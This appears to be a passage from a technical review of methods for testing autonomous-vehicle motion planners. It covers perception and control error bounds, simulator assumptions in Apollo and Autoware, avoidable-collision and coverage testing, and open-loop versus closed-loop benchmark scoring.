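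A probability for one frame also does not apply to a whole drive. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, explain that perception errors at successive moments depend on each other. One valid way to account for this is to divide the permitted probability of failure for the whole period by the number of frames. A five-second stop at ten frames per second has 50 frames, so for 99% confidence in the whole stop, the bound on perception error has to hold with 99.98% confidence in each frame. Over longer periods, the bounds become too wide to be practical.

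Treating the frames as independent would lead to the opposite mistake. If a detector misses vehicles in 1% of frames, ten misses in a row would seem almost impossible. But a detector that misses an oddly shaped trailer once will probably miss it in the next frame too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that missing a slower vehicle 100 metres ahead for a tenth of a second makes no noticeable difference to the ride, but that holds only if the detector picks the vehicle up in the next frame.

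Geng and colleagues reduce the excess width by setting separate bounds for different vehicle conditions, such as high speed, which may blur a camera image. In tests on a simple car-control problem and a one-tenth-scale racing car, their bounds gave much smaller ranges of possible positions than an earlier method that varied the bounds over time. The method makes long-lasting errors easier to include in a proof, but it still needs recorded drives that represent the conditions the car will meet.

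Errors in one module can also change the bound for another. Control uses the car's estimated position, so if localisation is wrong by half a metre, the controller can hold the car half a metre off the plan while measuring no tracking error. A test that gives the controller the car's true position would miss this. The effect on safety depends on what is nearby. Perception may misplace a detected vehicle by the same half metre, which cancels the error, but the error remains for a kerb stored in the map. The control contract therefore has to state how much localisation error it allows, and the test has to include that much error.

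### Conditions and the cost of caution

Each bound holds only under certain conditions. The 3 metres for delay apply at 15 metres per second; at 30 metres per second, the car would cover 6 metres during the delay. The drone's 0.81 metres apply only up to the stated wind speed. For perception, even listing the conditions that matter is harder. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) developed a method that searches for these conditions in automated flight, and found that a low sun could make a landing unsafe. Li, Ji and colleagues later extended perception contracts to find the range of lighting and other conditions in which a landing system remains stable. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a review of the assumptions behind safety proofs, found that the proofs state perception assumptions less often than one would expect, given how often perception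 errors contribute to unsafe behaviour.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) shows how much the conditions can matter. The researchers tested simulated cruise control and lane keeping in 54 scenarios, combining three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather. With perfect perception, all 54 drives were safe. With real camera-based perception, the nine drives in clear weather were safe and the other 45 were not. The researchers chose the other five kinds of weather to be difficult, so these figures are not a failure rate for ordinary driving.

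They then used the idea of a perception contract in reverse, while the car was driving. A neural network estimated the set of true situations that could have produced each observation, and the controller acted on the riskiest one. This made 42 of the 54 drives safe. In the 12 that still failed, the true situation had at times been outside the estimated set. The safety proof was correct, but it assumed that the set contained the true situation. On separate test data, this held 91.2% of the time.

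With the extra caution, the corrected cars took on average only 2.8% longer than cars with perfect perception, but they only had to follow a lane and another vehicle. In tighter spaces, the margins soon use up the available room. A car 1.9 metres wide has 0.8 metres on each side in a lane 3.5 metres wide. The bounds of 0.5 metres for perception and 0.3 metres for control use all of that space, even with no delay, so a car in the middle of its lane could not pass a vehicle standing right on the lane line.

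Assuming the worst about things the car can't see is more restrictive still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car waiting to join a main road where a building blocks its view. A hidden car going fast enough could always arrive in time to hit it, so a car that allows for every speed never joins. On a motorway, a car that allows for a stationary vehicle hidden by the one in front has to keep a gap of about 45 metres at 30 metres per second, even with very strong brakes. Drivers in ordinary traffic often leave less. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead let the car assume that hidden vehicles stay below a set speed and that the driver ahead is also keeping a safe distance. The waiting car can then join the main road, but the guarantee no longer covers a hidden car that exceeds that speed.

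## Planner tests that assume perfect perception and control

Many tests of a planner on its own use no contracts and assume perfect perception and control. In the margin rule, this means setting a, b and d to zero. A plan then passes if it misses the obstacle's reported position by any distance, however small. Much of this assumption is built into the test software, more so in Apollo's tools than in Autoware's.

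### How simulators build in the assumption

Apollo includes a planning simulator called SimControl. Apollo's developers describe it in the code documentation as simulating "perfect control" in an ideal world, where the car is always exactly where the planner wants it, at the planned speed and acceleration. SimControl uses neither the controller nor a model of the vehicle. It regularly sends simulated messages with the car's position and state, and the planner replans from there. These messages contain no obstacles, so the tester needs another source for them. Apollo's *Dreamview FAQs* recommends SimControl for debugging planning algorithms, and Huai and colleagues also used it.

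SimControl does not simulate braking delays, so the plan from the earlier braking example would stop the car without a collision. Since version 5.0, Apollo has also offered a more realistic option. According to Apollo's *Dynamic model*, the control module receives the plan and sends its output to a model of how the car really moves.

Autoware's planning simulator takes commands rather than trajectories, so the real controller has to run. According to Autoware's *simple_planning_simulator*, its purpose is to test planning and control together. It calculates the car's motion in two dimensions but not collisions, so a separate program has to check for those. The tester chooses among several kinds of vehicle model:

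| Vehicle model | How the simulated car responds to a command |
|---|---|
| Ideal | Immediately and exactly |
| Delay | After a dead time, and then gradually |
| Delay with acceleration map | As above, but the braking or acceleration achieved also depends on speed |
| Learned | As a learned model predicts |

Another option, Autoware's *ACTUATION_CMD model*, accepts the accelerator and brake commands a real vehicle would receive. Even the ideal model assumes less than SimControl does, because the controller can still follow the plan badly.

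The sample configuration in Autoware's *Creating vehicle model* uses a delay model. By default, the simulated car doesn't respond to an acceleration command for 0.1 seconds, then takes another 0.1 seconds to reach 63% of the commanded value. Over a long stop, this has almost the same effect as brakes that respond 0.2 seconds late, so the simulator would include the 3 metres that caused the collision in the example.

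The acceleration map can matter more than the delay. In the documentation's sample map, a command to brake at 3 metres per second squared produces only about 2.4 when the car is travelling at 15 metres per second, and doesn't produce the full 3 until the car slows to about 6 metres per second. With a constant command of 3, a car travelling at 15 metres per second would need about 43 metres to stop, instead of 37.5. It would hit a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead unless the controller or a later plan commanded harder braking.

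TIER IV, a company that develops Autoware, offers a scenario simulator that can skip sensing and perception and send the planner the true positions of other vehicles as if perception had produced them. TIER IV's *Configuring Perception Topics* describes this as the right set-up for testing planning separately from the accuracy of perception. It also warns that such a test can't show how well the planner tolerates faults, and that the information arrives unrealistically fast. Testers can therefore drop messages at random, delay them or shift the reported positions by random amounts, though all three settings are zero by default.

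These positions are exact, but some objects may be missing. By default, the simulator reports only the objects that its simulated LiDAR detects. Autoware's own source of artificial objects, *dummy_perception_publisher*, is even less perfect, with a documented default visible range of 100 metres and detection rate of 80%. Traffic lights also have a convenient default. According to Autoware's *Planning simulation*, every light counts as green until the tester sets it, so a car that crosses a junction smoothly may never have had to deal with a red light.

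Some researchers have long wanted more realistic planner tests. *A Lightweight Simulator for Autonomous Driving Motion Planning Development* lists imperfect inputs and inexact execution of the plan among the requirements for a planning simulator.

### Collisions that other settings would avoid

A simulated car can crash without any error by its planner, for example when another vehicle swerves into it from a metre away. A tester who finds a collision therefore has to work out whether the planner could have avoided it.

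One approach is the comparison of settings that Tang and colleagues describe. Calò, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Search-Based Testing and Automatic Reconfiguration of a Path Planner*, worked with an industrial planner that lists possible paths, gives each one a cost and selects the cheapest. The cost is a weighted sum, so the weights determine how much each consideration, such as safety or comfort, counts. Suppose such a planner has to choose between two ways of braking:

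| Path | Danger | Discomfort | Cost if both weights are 1 | Cost if danger has weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake firmly | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Brake gently | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

With equal weights, the planner brakes gently. If gentle braking leads to a collision that firm braking would have prevented, the collision is avoidable, because a higher weight on danger would have made the planner brake firmly.

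Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared two ways of finding avoidable collisions. A sequential search, based on industrial practice, first looks for a collision and then for settings that avoid it. A combined search looks for both at once. The combined search found more avoidable collisions, including some where the sequential search found none. The sequential search may first find collisions so severe that no settings can prevent them.

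A failure in this test proves that the planner's existing code could have made a better choice in that scenario with different settings. Those settings may not be better overall, since a higher weight on danger might make the car stop needlessly elsewhere. If the search finds no avoidable collision, the planner may still be at fault, because its list of possible paths may not include the safe one, and then no choice of weights would select it.

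Other researchers separate avoidable from unavoidable collisions without relying on one planner's settings. In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) simulated intersections with road users who behave in varied ways, and searched for collisions that revealed defects specific to the planner. *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tran, Riviere and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing studies still lack a principled way to distinguish the two kinds of collision, and offers benchmarks that define the distinction formally.

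A simpler rule in *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) looks at the last two seconds before the impact. The collision counts as avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the car has at least 5 metres of space to one side or more clear road ahead than

v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres

where v is the car's speed and 6.5 metres per second squared is the assumed maximum braking. In the earlier collision with late brakes, the car is travelling at 7.7 metres per second two seconds before the impact, with 9.5 metres left. The rule requires only 6.1, so the collision counts as avoidable. But a planner with a braking limit of 3 metres per second squared could not have avoided it at that point. The researchers call their measure weak evidence that a system has a correctable fault, which seems right: the example shows that someone could have prevented the collision, but not whether the problem was the planner, its braking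 limit or the brakes.

### Whether the scenarios exercise the planner's settings

A large set of scenarios may still test only a few of the planner's decisions. If one path is much better than all the others, the planner will choose it however it weights danger against comfort, so the scenario doesn't test that weighting.

*A Mutation-based Approach for Assessing Weight Coverage of a Path Planner* introduced a way to measure this by changing the weights in a planner's cost function and rerunning the test scenarios. A weight is covered if at least one scenario reveals the change. In the braking table, doubling the weight on danger switches the planner from gentle to firm braking, so the scenario covers that weight. Raising the weight only to 1.4 would leave gentle braking with the lower cost, 5.2 against 5.4, and the scenario would miss the change. The result can therefore depend on how much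 the tester changes the weight. A follow-up, *Achieving Weight Coverage for an Autonomous Driving System with Search-based Test Generation* (2020), addressed how to generate scenarios that achieve weight coverage.

*Parameter Coverage for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems under Uncertainty* (Laurent, Klikovits and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea from weights to other parameters, such as the thresholds at which a system switches from one decision to another. A scenario covers a parameter if changing the parameter's value changes the simulation result. Because two simulations of the same scenario can differ slightly even when no parameter changes, the researchers ran each version several times and used statistics to decide whether a difference was more than random variation. In experiments on a driving system called Autonomoose, the measure distinguished between scenarios, and shortcuts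 kept the amount of computation manageable.

These methods test the scenarios more than the planner. If a weight is uncovered, the test set contains no scenario in which that change to the weight makes a difference, so a wrong value could pass every test. Covering a weight shows only that its value affected the outcome. The planner may have chosen badly with both values, and the tester still needs an oracle to find out.

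### Scenarios that leave little room

Most traffic situations are easy, so a planner can drive for a long time in a simulator without facing a difficult decision. *Automatic Generation of Safety-Critical Test Scenarios for Collision Avoidance of Road Vehicles* (Althoff and Lutz, 2018) proposed making easy situations harder by reducing the car's drivable area. A car's drivable area is the area of road it could occupy at a given future moment without having collided and without an inevitable collision ahead. When this area is small, few plans are safe, and the planner has to find one of them.

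The method starts with an ordinary situation and a small target for the drivable area. It then changes the starting positions and speeds of the vehicles to minimise

Σ wₖ (Aₖ − Rₖ)²

where Aₖ is the drivable area at time step k, Rₖ is the target and wₖ determines how much that moment counts. There is no formula that links the starting conditions directly to the area. The program therefore changes each starting value slightly, recalculates the area, and uses the differences to estimate which combination of changes will bring it closest to the target. If a change removes the drivable area completely, the program repeatedly halves the change until some safe motion exists again. Then it starts another round.

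Althoff and Lutz applied this to three situations. On a rural road, a construction site blocked the car's lane for about 60 metres while a wide truck and another car approached in the opposite lane. The program raised the self-driving car's speed from 18 to 27.5 metres per second, started the truck inside the construction area, and slowed the second oncoming car from 28 to 14 metres per second. The self-driving car then had to brake hard for the truck and accelerate through the gap before the second car arrived. The program found this scenario in 35 seconds on an ordinary laptop processor. In a simpler case, with one obstacle on a straight road, the program raised the car's speed from 20 to 44.8 metres per second, which made a collision almost impossible to avoid.

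The paper doesn't test a particular planner, but it provides a strong basis for doing so. If a planner crashes in such a scenario, the calculation has already shown that the car could have avoided the crash. That conclusion depends on how the tester represents the other vehicles. If each one follows a single fixed path, avoiding the crash may require knowing in advance what its driver will do. If the calculation instead excludes every place the other vehicles might reach, the remaining drivable area doesn't depend on that knowledge. In both cases, the drivable area depends on the model of the self-driving car. A real car that brakes more slowly than the model would have a smaller drivable area, and might have none.

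A pass shows that the planner found one of the safe motions in that situation. Althoff and Lutz don't guarantee that their method finds the hardest version of the situation, and the method changes only the starting conditions. A planner that can handle a truck starting in an awkward position may still fail if the truck changes speed partway through the test.

### Planners that stop when they should not

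Collision tests can't reveal a planner that is too cautious. A car that stops permanently on an empty road will not hit anything, but it can strand its passengers and block other traffic. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched for this kind of fault with PlanFuzz, a program that tests planners by fuzzing, or repeatedly changing their inputs to look for failures.

PlanFuzz tests a planner with objects that an attacker could physically place near the road but that pose no danger to the car. Its oracle is a set of planning invariants, which are rules for when the planner should not give up its intended manoeuvre. For instance, an object that lies completely outside the car's path should not make it stop. PlanFuzz places objects so that they meet a rule's conditions, then runs the planner. If the planner still stops or abandons the manoeuvre, it has broken the rule.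 PlanFuzz also estimates how close the planner came to the wrong decision and uses that estimate to guide the next change to the objects.

This oracle avoids much of the problem of defining a correct trajectory. The tester only needs to know that a harmless object should not stop the car, not which path past it is best. Wan and colleagues tested three behaviour planners from practical driving systems and found nine previously unknown faults, with no false alarms. They then used simulations and data from real vehicles to check how realistic the faults were.

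A failure in PlanFuzz proves that the planner can be too cautious in a situation where the correct response is clear. A pass does not show that the planner is cautious enough, because a planner that ignored every object would also satisfy a rule that harmless objects should not stop the car.

### SafePlanner

The 2026 framework *SafePlanner* focuses on the planner but runs all of Apollo 7.0 in a simulator. It is therefore a system test that does not assume perfect perception or control, which makes it a useful comparison with tests that run the planner alone.

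The researchers first read the code of Apollo's planner, which sorts each driving situation into one of 14 "scenes", such as following a lane or turning left at a traffic light. The code allows 80 transitions between scenes, including from a scene to itself. The researchers could test only 30 of these, because some map information was missing and they did not want to change some settings. They combined the 30 transitions with 32 behaviours of one other vehicle travelling in the same direction, such as braking ahead or cutting in from the left. After leaving out impossible combinations, they had 712 starting scenarios.

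A genetic algorithm then changed the other vehicle's position, movement and initial speed, and kept the most promising versions for further changes. It scored each version by the distance between the vehicles, the car's distance from the centre of the lane and the angle between the car and the lane. Under the three oracles, a test failed if the car collided with something, stood still for too long, or did not complete its task, such as reaching its destination or making an emergency stop.

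Of 20,635 tests, 520 failed, or about 2.5%. The researchers sorted the failures into 156 distinct cases and traced these to 15 causes, 14 of them previously unknown:

| Fault | Failures | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to turn at an intersection | 88 | Optimisation |
| Gets stuck or collides while using a neighbouring lane to pass | 68 | Optimisation |
| Keeps changing where to pull over | 65 | Configuration |
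| Fails to make an emergency stop | 54 | Design |
| Fails to turn at an intersection after choosing a new route | 50 | Configuration and optimisation |
| Gets stuck at a stop sign after choosing a new route | 48 | Configuration and design |
| Gets stuck behind a vehicle | 30 | Missing function |
| Gets stuck at a stop sign | 25 | Optimisation |
| Fails to pull over near an intersection | 25 | Missing function |
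| Gets stuck or collides while steering slightly around an object | 23 | Configuration |
| Collides with a vehicle that cuts in | 20 | Optimisation |
| Fails to pull over because of an obstacle | 13 | Missing function |
| Fails to reach its destination | 6 | Missing function |
| Gets stuck during a left turn | 3 | Optimisation |
| Collides with a stopped vehicle | 2 | Optimisation |

At least 407 of the 520 failures involved no collision, so an oracle that checked only for crashes would have missed most of them. Configuration errors are wrong parameter values, design errors are wrong decision rules, and optimisation errors arise when the planner calculates its path or speed. The researchers patched the three faults involving configuration and the choice of a new route or a place to pull over, and the one that occurred when steering around an object. All four disappeared with no apparent side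 effects, which is good evidence that the researchers had found the right causes. For the other 11, the diagnosis rests on their analysis of the system's messages and simulator data.

One patched fault was in a check the planner made before changing lanes. The centres of the two lanes had to be less than 3.8 metres apart, which was the mapped lane width of 3.5 metres plus a buffer of 0.3. The measured distance was 3.88 metres, so the planner ruled out the lane change without telling the driver, and the car stopped. A test on a simple road with lanes exactly 3.5 metres apart would not have found this fault.

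In another patched case, the car chose a new route just after its front had crossed the line at a stop sign. Apollo stops a car by placing a virtual wall in front of it. Only the part of the planner that handles stop signs could remove this wall, but because the car was already past the line, the planner treated the situation as ordinary driving in a lane. The wall stayed in place and the car never moved again. A module test with perfectly accurate inputs could reveal this error in the planner's logic, as long as those inputs included a new route just after the car's front crossed the line.

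The collision with a stopped vehicle is harder to reproduce with perfect perception. Apollo did not detect the vehicle reliably until it was about 20 metres away. The researchers calculated that the car needed about 6.5 metres to stop at its maximum braking of 6 metres per second squared, which implies a speed of nearly 9 metres per second. The car had more than enough room to stop, but the planner's path optimisation, which favoured a comfortable ride, prevented it from braking hard enough. With perfect perception, the planner would have received the vehicle's position much earlier and might have stopped the car gently. A module test could still reveal the fault, but only if the tester thought to make the vehicle appear 20 metres ahead.

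To see how much their design helped, the researchers ran SafePlanner and three simpler versions for nine hours each. SafePlanner found ten distinct faults, while random testing found four. The version without the systematic scenarios and the version without the genetic algorithm each found seven.

SafePlanner's tests also did not run all of the planner's code. They ran 83.63% of the functions in the code they examined and 63.22% of the possible outcomes of its decisions. One stage of a right turn, in which the car should creep forward, never ran because the car's configured speed always caused the planner to skip it. Running more scenarios with the same settings would not have tested that stage.

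### What a failure with perfect inputs proves

People usually defend isolated tests by arguing that a planner has a real defect if it fails with perfect inputs. If the planner receives the exact position of a stopped vehicle and still plans to drive into it, perception can't be responsible, and if the simulator also carries out the plan exactly, control can't be responsible either.

This argument is good when the correct response is clear, as it is for a stopped vehicle with plenty of room to brake. It is weaker when the planner starts from a situation it would never have entered. In Althoff and Lutz's simplest example, the car is travelling towards an obstacle at 44.8 metres per second, or about 160 km/h. A planner that crashes from there might always slow down much earlier when it drives the whole approach itself. Its response may still reveal a weakness, but the failure is weak evidence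 of how often that weakness would cause a crash.

Perfect inputs can also cause errors in a planner designed to correct for imperfect ones. Suppose perception takes 0.2 seconds, and the planner compensates by moving each vehicle's reported position forward by the distance the vehicle covers in that time. If a simulator reports the position of a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second without any delay, the planner will place the vehicle 2 metres too far ahead and could fail the test as a result.

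Perfect inputs also leave out situations that a real planner has to handle. For example, perception might lose a stopped vehicle for half a second, during which a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 7.5 metres. A good planner might keep braking because the vehicle was there a moment ago, while a bad one might accelerate. Both could pass every test in which the vehicle stays visible. TIER IV's settings let a tester look for this difference by dropping messages, but random gaps are usually too short to imitate a detector that keeps missing an object.

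False objects are harder to test. None of TIER IV's settings adds an object that doesn't exist. A tester can insert one by hand, but in a single frame the planner can't distinguish it from a real one, so braking for it is correct. The tester can judge how the planner handles false objects only over several frames, for example when an obstacle appears, disappears and returns a metre to the left. The tester then has to decide how soon the planner should treat the road as clear, which depends on how often the car's perception system produces that kind of error.

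## Tests that replay recorded inputs to the planner

A tester can use recorded inputs instead of guessing how often perception loses an object or reports one that isn't there. The tester saves the planner's inputs during a drive or a simulation of the whole system, and replays them to the planner later. Engineers use these open-loop tests to reproduce failures, and researchers use them to compare planners with human drivers.

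### Why a system test may not repeat

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails with the same software. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) studied such tests in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. According to a summary in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), about a third of the scenarios were potentially flaky, for reasons that included bugs in the simulator and its use of a rendering engine. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) also found that flaky results were common and could significantly change the outcome of a test campaign.

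The timing of the driving system's messages adds further variation. Huai and colleagues generated 6,158 scenarios with eight programs that search for dangerous traffic situations. They tried to repeat 658 collisions from these scenarios nine times each, and 187 did not recur in at least one rerun.

Collisions that occur in only some simulations make repairs hard to check. Suppose a collision occurs in one simulation out of 18. After changing the planner, an engineer would need 53 simulations in a row without a collision before the chance of seeing such a run with an ineffective change fell below 5%. A planner test that fails every time until someone changes the planner would avoid most of those simulations.

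### How DeFT rebuilds the planner's inputs

Huai and colleagues built a tool called DeFT to produce such tests. It records the messages that the modules exchange during a system test. The recording contains every plan and every message the planner might have used, but it doesn't show which messages went into which frame, so DeFT has to work that out.

Suppose a prediction message appeared at 5.08 seconds and the planner published a plan at 5.30. In Apollo, a new prediction message triggers the planner, so the planner assembled its frame at some point between those times. DeFT picks a random moment in that interval, say 5.10. If localisation published positions at 5.07, 5.09 and 5.11 seconds, the last is too late, and DeFT will probably choose the one from 5.09. It sometimes chooses an older one, because a message can reach the planner late, but it never chooses a message older than the one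 of the same type in the previous frame.

DeFT then runs the frames in order, to restore the planner's memory, and compares each new plan P′ with the recorded plan P, using the distance

D(P, P′) = √ Σ [(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² + (yᵢ − y′ᵢ)²]

where the sum runs over all points of the plan. This distance grows with the number of points. If a plan has 100 points and each one is 0.1 metres off, D is 1 metre.

A more direct method is to change the planner's code so that it saves its inputs while it runs. When the researchers tried this, it added about 50 milliseconds (23%) to each planning cycle. A slower planner receives different combinations of messages, so the recording would change the timing that engineers want to reproduce. DeFT takes about as long per frame, but does its work after the simulation has ended.

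### How closely the replayed plans match

The original simulations contained 231,463 plans. The researchers counted how many of them DeFT reproduced, and how many an ordinary rerun of the system test reproduced on average:

| Largest distance D that counts as a match | DeFT | Rerun of the system test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m (identical) | 224,888 (97.2%) | 1,116 (0.5%) |
| 0.1 m | 228,956 (98.9%) | 52,586 (22.7%) |
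| 1.62 m | 229,108 (99.0%) | 144,806 (62.6%) |
| 6.99 m | 229,915 (99.3%) | 166,729 (72.0%) |

Counting only exact matches exaggerates DeFT's advantage, because a plan that differs by a few millimetres leads to the same driving. The last row gives a fairer comparison. In reruns that repeated the collision, three-quarters of the plans were within 6.99 metres of the original, and DeFT still does much better by that standard.

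For scenarios from the eight programs, system tests took an average of 57 to 334 seconds to reproduce a failure, including repeated attempts, and planner tests took 15 to 79 seconds. The planner test times exclude rebuilding the frames, which took another 13 to 45 seconds per scenario. For one program, AV-Fuzzer, planner tests took 46% less time than system tests, but with rebuilding included, the first run would take only about 25% less. An engineer has to rebuild the frames only once, however, and can then rerun the test after every change to the planner.

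Huai and colleagues also tried DeFT on Autoware, using scenarios from its official test suite. When they repeated the system tests, the median distance between new and original plans was between 0.31 and 0.87 metres, and the largest was 1,527 metres. With DeFT, at least three-quarters of the plans were identical to the originals, and the largest distance was 10.37 metres. The method therefore works on a second driving system, although many of these scenarios involved little more than driving straight. The check compared plans rather than collisions, so the evidence about reproducing failures comes only from Apollo.

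### When the planner changes

DeFT is the best recent case for testing a planner in isolation, because its inputs are realistic and its tests have a clear link to a collision. Both advantages come from an earlier system test, so DeFT can't discover the first collision, and its recordings include only the perception errors that occurred in that simulation. The simulations in this study used SimControl, so there were no sensor errors to record.

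The link to the collision also depends on the car reaching each planned point on time. SimControl is designed so that it always does. A real car might arrive late and miss the obstacle, or follow a harmless plan badly and hit it.

For an engineer who wants to repair the planner, the rule for passing matters more. The test fails if the planner produces a plan close enough to the faulty one. If the old plan hits a vehicle on the left and the changed planner swerves right into a different vehicle, the test passes because the new plan is far from the old one.

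The test can also fail a safe plan. Suppose a repair moves the last 20 points of a plan one metre sideways, which is enough to clear the obstacle. The distance D between the old and new plans is √20, or about 4.5 metres. With a threshold of 6.99 metres, the test would fail the new plan for being too similar to the faulty one. A lower threshold avoids this but lets more bad plans pass. An engineer could deal with both problems by also checking the new plan for collisions with the recorded obstacles.

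The recorded inputs still don't respond to the repaired planner's decisions. Suppose the old planner kept the car at 10 metres per second, and the repaired one starts braking at 3 metres per second squared. The recorded car continues at 10 metres per second, so after *t* seconds it is 1.5*t*² metres ahead of the position the repaired planner had planned. Under the rule in the Baidu patent, with its example threshold of 5 metres, the planner would keep extending its own plan for about 1.8 seconds. It would then start again from the recorded car's position and speed, in a situation its own braking would have prevented.

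The recorded inputs are therefore certain to be right only up to the first frame where the changed planner makes a different decision. If the original planner made the faulty decision in that frame, replay can show that the changed planner no longer makes it. To find out what happens next, the engineer has to run a closed-loop simulation.

This limit matters less when a change should not affect driving, such as a rewrite to make the code faster. Because the planner is deterministic, every plan should stay the same, and any difference suggests that the new code caused it. Huai and colleagues recommend module tests for this purpose, which may be the best use of such tests.

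### Scoring plans against a human driver

Researchers also replay recordings of people driving, most of which contain no collision. The planner receives data about the driver's surroundings at one moment, and the test compares its plan with what the driver did next. The tester doesn't have to specify the right plan for each of thousands of situations, but the test treats the driver's choice as the correct one.

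*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such scores agree with closed-loop results. Its nuPlan benchmark contains 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. The positions of other road users come from software that could use later sensor data to correct earlier detections. Planners therefore received a nearly perfect description of the scene, except in a separate test with degraded perception.

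The open-loop score depends only on how close the plan is to the human's path, timing and heading. In closed loop, a controller and a simple vehicle model carry out the plan, and the score covers collisions, leaving the road, driving on the wrong side, progress, speeding and comfort. Other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react to the car ahead of them. Both kinds of score run from 0 to 1:

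| Planner | How it works | Open loop | Closed loop, recorded traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Drives straight at constant speed | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| IDM | Follows the lane and adjusts speed to the vehicle ahead | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Raster | Neural network that receives the scene as an image | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| UrbanDriver | Neural network that receives the scene as lists of objects and lanes | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

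IDM, the Intelligent Driver Model, is a formula for following another vehicle. The IDM planner did much worse than both neural networks in open loop but better than either in closed loop. Karnchanachari and colleagues point out that the reactive traffic uses a similar formula, which may have favoured the IDM planner. This can't be the whole explanation, because the planner also led when the traffic followed the recording.

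The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained UrbanDriver on Las Vegas alone and tested it in other cities. Its open-loop score, which measures resemblance to human driving, was 0.91 in Las Vegas and 0.57 in Boston. Its closed-loop score with reactive traffic, which measures driving performance, differed much less, at 0.57 in Las Vegas and 0.50 in Boston.

### Why resemblance is a poor measure of driving

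One reason for the disagreement is that a safe plan can differ greatly from what the human driver did. Suppose the driver passes a parked car with 0.4 metres to spare. One planner copies the driver's speed but stays half a metre closer to the parked car, and so hits it. Another follows the driver's path exactly but drives 1 metre per second more slowly. If positions are sampled once a second for eight seconds, the first plan is on average 0.5 metres from the driver's position and the second is 4.5 metres away, so a score based on this distance ranks the plan that collides above the safe one.

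Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found a negative correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores in nuPlan. They argue that predicting what a human driver will do and driving well are different tasks. Open-loop scoring penalizes a planner for choosing a different but acceptable lane, and it does not penalize small errors that build up, which lower only the closed-loop score. Even within one planner, changing the acceleration setting of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) improved one score and lowered the other.

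One experiment changed only the part of each plan more than two seconds ahead. A learned correction moved these later points closer to what a human would do, and the open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84 out of 100. The closed-loop score stayed the same because the car replaces its plan long before it reaches those points. Half of the higher open-loop score therefore came from parts of the plan that the car never followed.

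The researchers also gave the simulator the human driver's own trajectory as a plan. It necessarily scored 100 in open loop, but in closed loop it scored 94 with recorded traffic and 80 with reactive traffic, in which other vehicles no longer behaved as they had for the human driver. Part of the loss came from the controller, which let the simulated car drift a little from the recorded path.

A planner can also score well without any information about the road. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on nuScenes, another collection of recorded drives, in which a small neural network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration matched the best open-loop results of its time. This is possible because the recorded motion already reflects the human driver's decisions. A car that is slowing down usually continues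 to slow down, and the network can predict this without knowing that there is a stopped vehicle ahead. In closed loop, no human would have started braking for that vehicle, so the network would have no slowdown to continue.

### Scoring the consequences of a plan

A better open-loop test can ignore resemblance and estimate what would happen if the car followed the plan. NAVSIM, a benchmark that appeared in 2024, does this for four seconds of driving. A controller and a vehicle model carry out the whole plan, while the surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements. The planner doesn't receive any new input during those four seconds. The score is

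NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C + 5 EP) / 12

where NC stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping enough time before a possible collision, C for comfort, and EP for progress along the route. A plan that makes 80% of the possible progress and is perfect otherwise scores 0.92. If the car leaves the drivable area, the score is zero however closely the plan resembles the human's.

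Wang and colleagues compared published results from NAVSIM with those from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark that uses CARLA. For eight planners with results on both, the rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean that the order was the same on both benchmarks. Of the 28 pairs of planners, 25 were in the same order on both. For the older measure, distance from the human's path, they reported a correlation of −0.36 across seven planners. The results they list give about −0.14, but with so few planners, neither figure is distinguishable from chance.

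The exceptions matter for safety claims. A planner called SafeDrive had the best NAVSIM results for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping its distance. It came third overall in NAVSIM but fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful because, by their own account, the version of Bench2Drive used for these eight planners counts slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. SafeDrive may still have been too hesitant to use gaps in traffic, but we can't tell from the published scores alone.

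The collision part of the NAVSIM score was a weak predictor of closed-loop results, with a correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.83 for progress. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 for collisions, a range too narrow for the low correlation to show that avoiding collisions is unimportant. The closed-loop results were also uncertain, since the same planner's Bench2Drive score can change by about 5 points out of 100 between runs.

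Four seconds is too short for some failures to develop. Wang and colleagues describe a planner that drives slightly too slowly and loses only about 2% of its progress score in NAVSIM. On a longer route, it might miss a green light, wait through the red phase and fall further behind. Replaying recorded traffic also hides problems. In real traffic, if the car cuts in sharply, the vehicle behind may have to brake or swerve, but in the recording it carries on as before.

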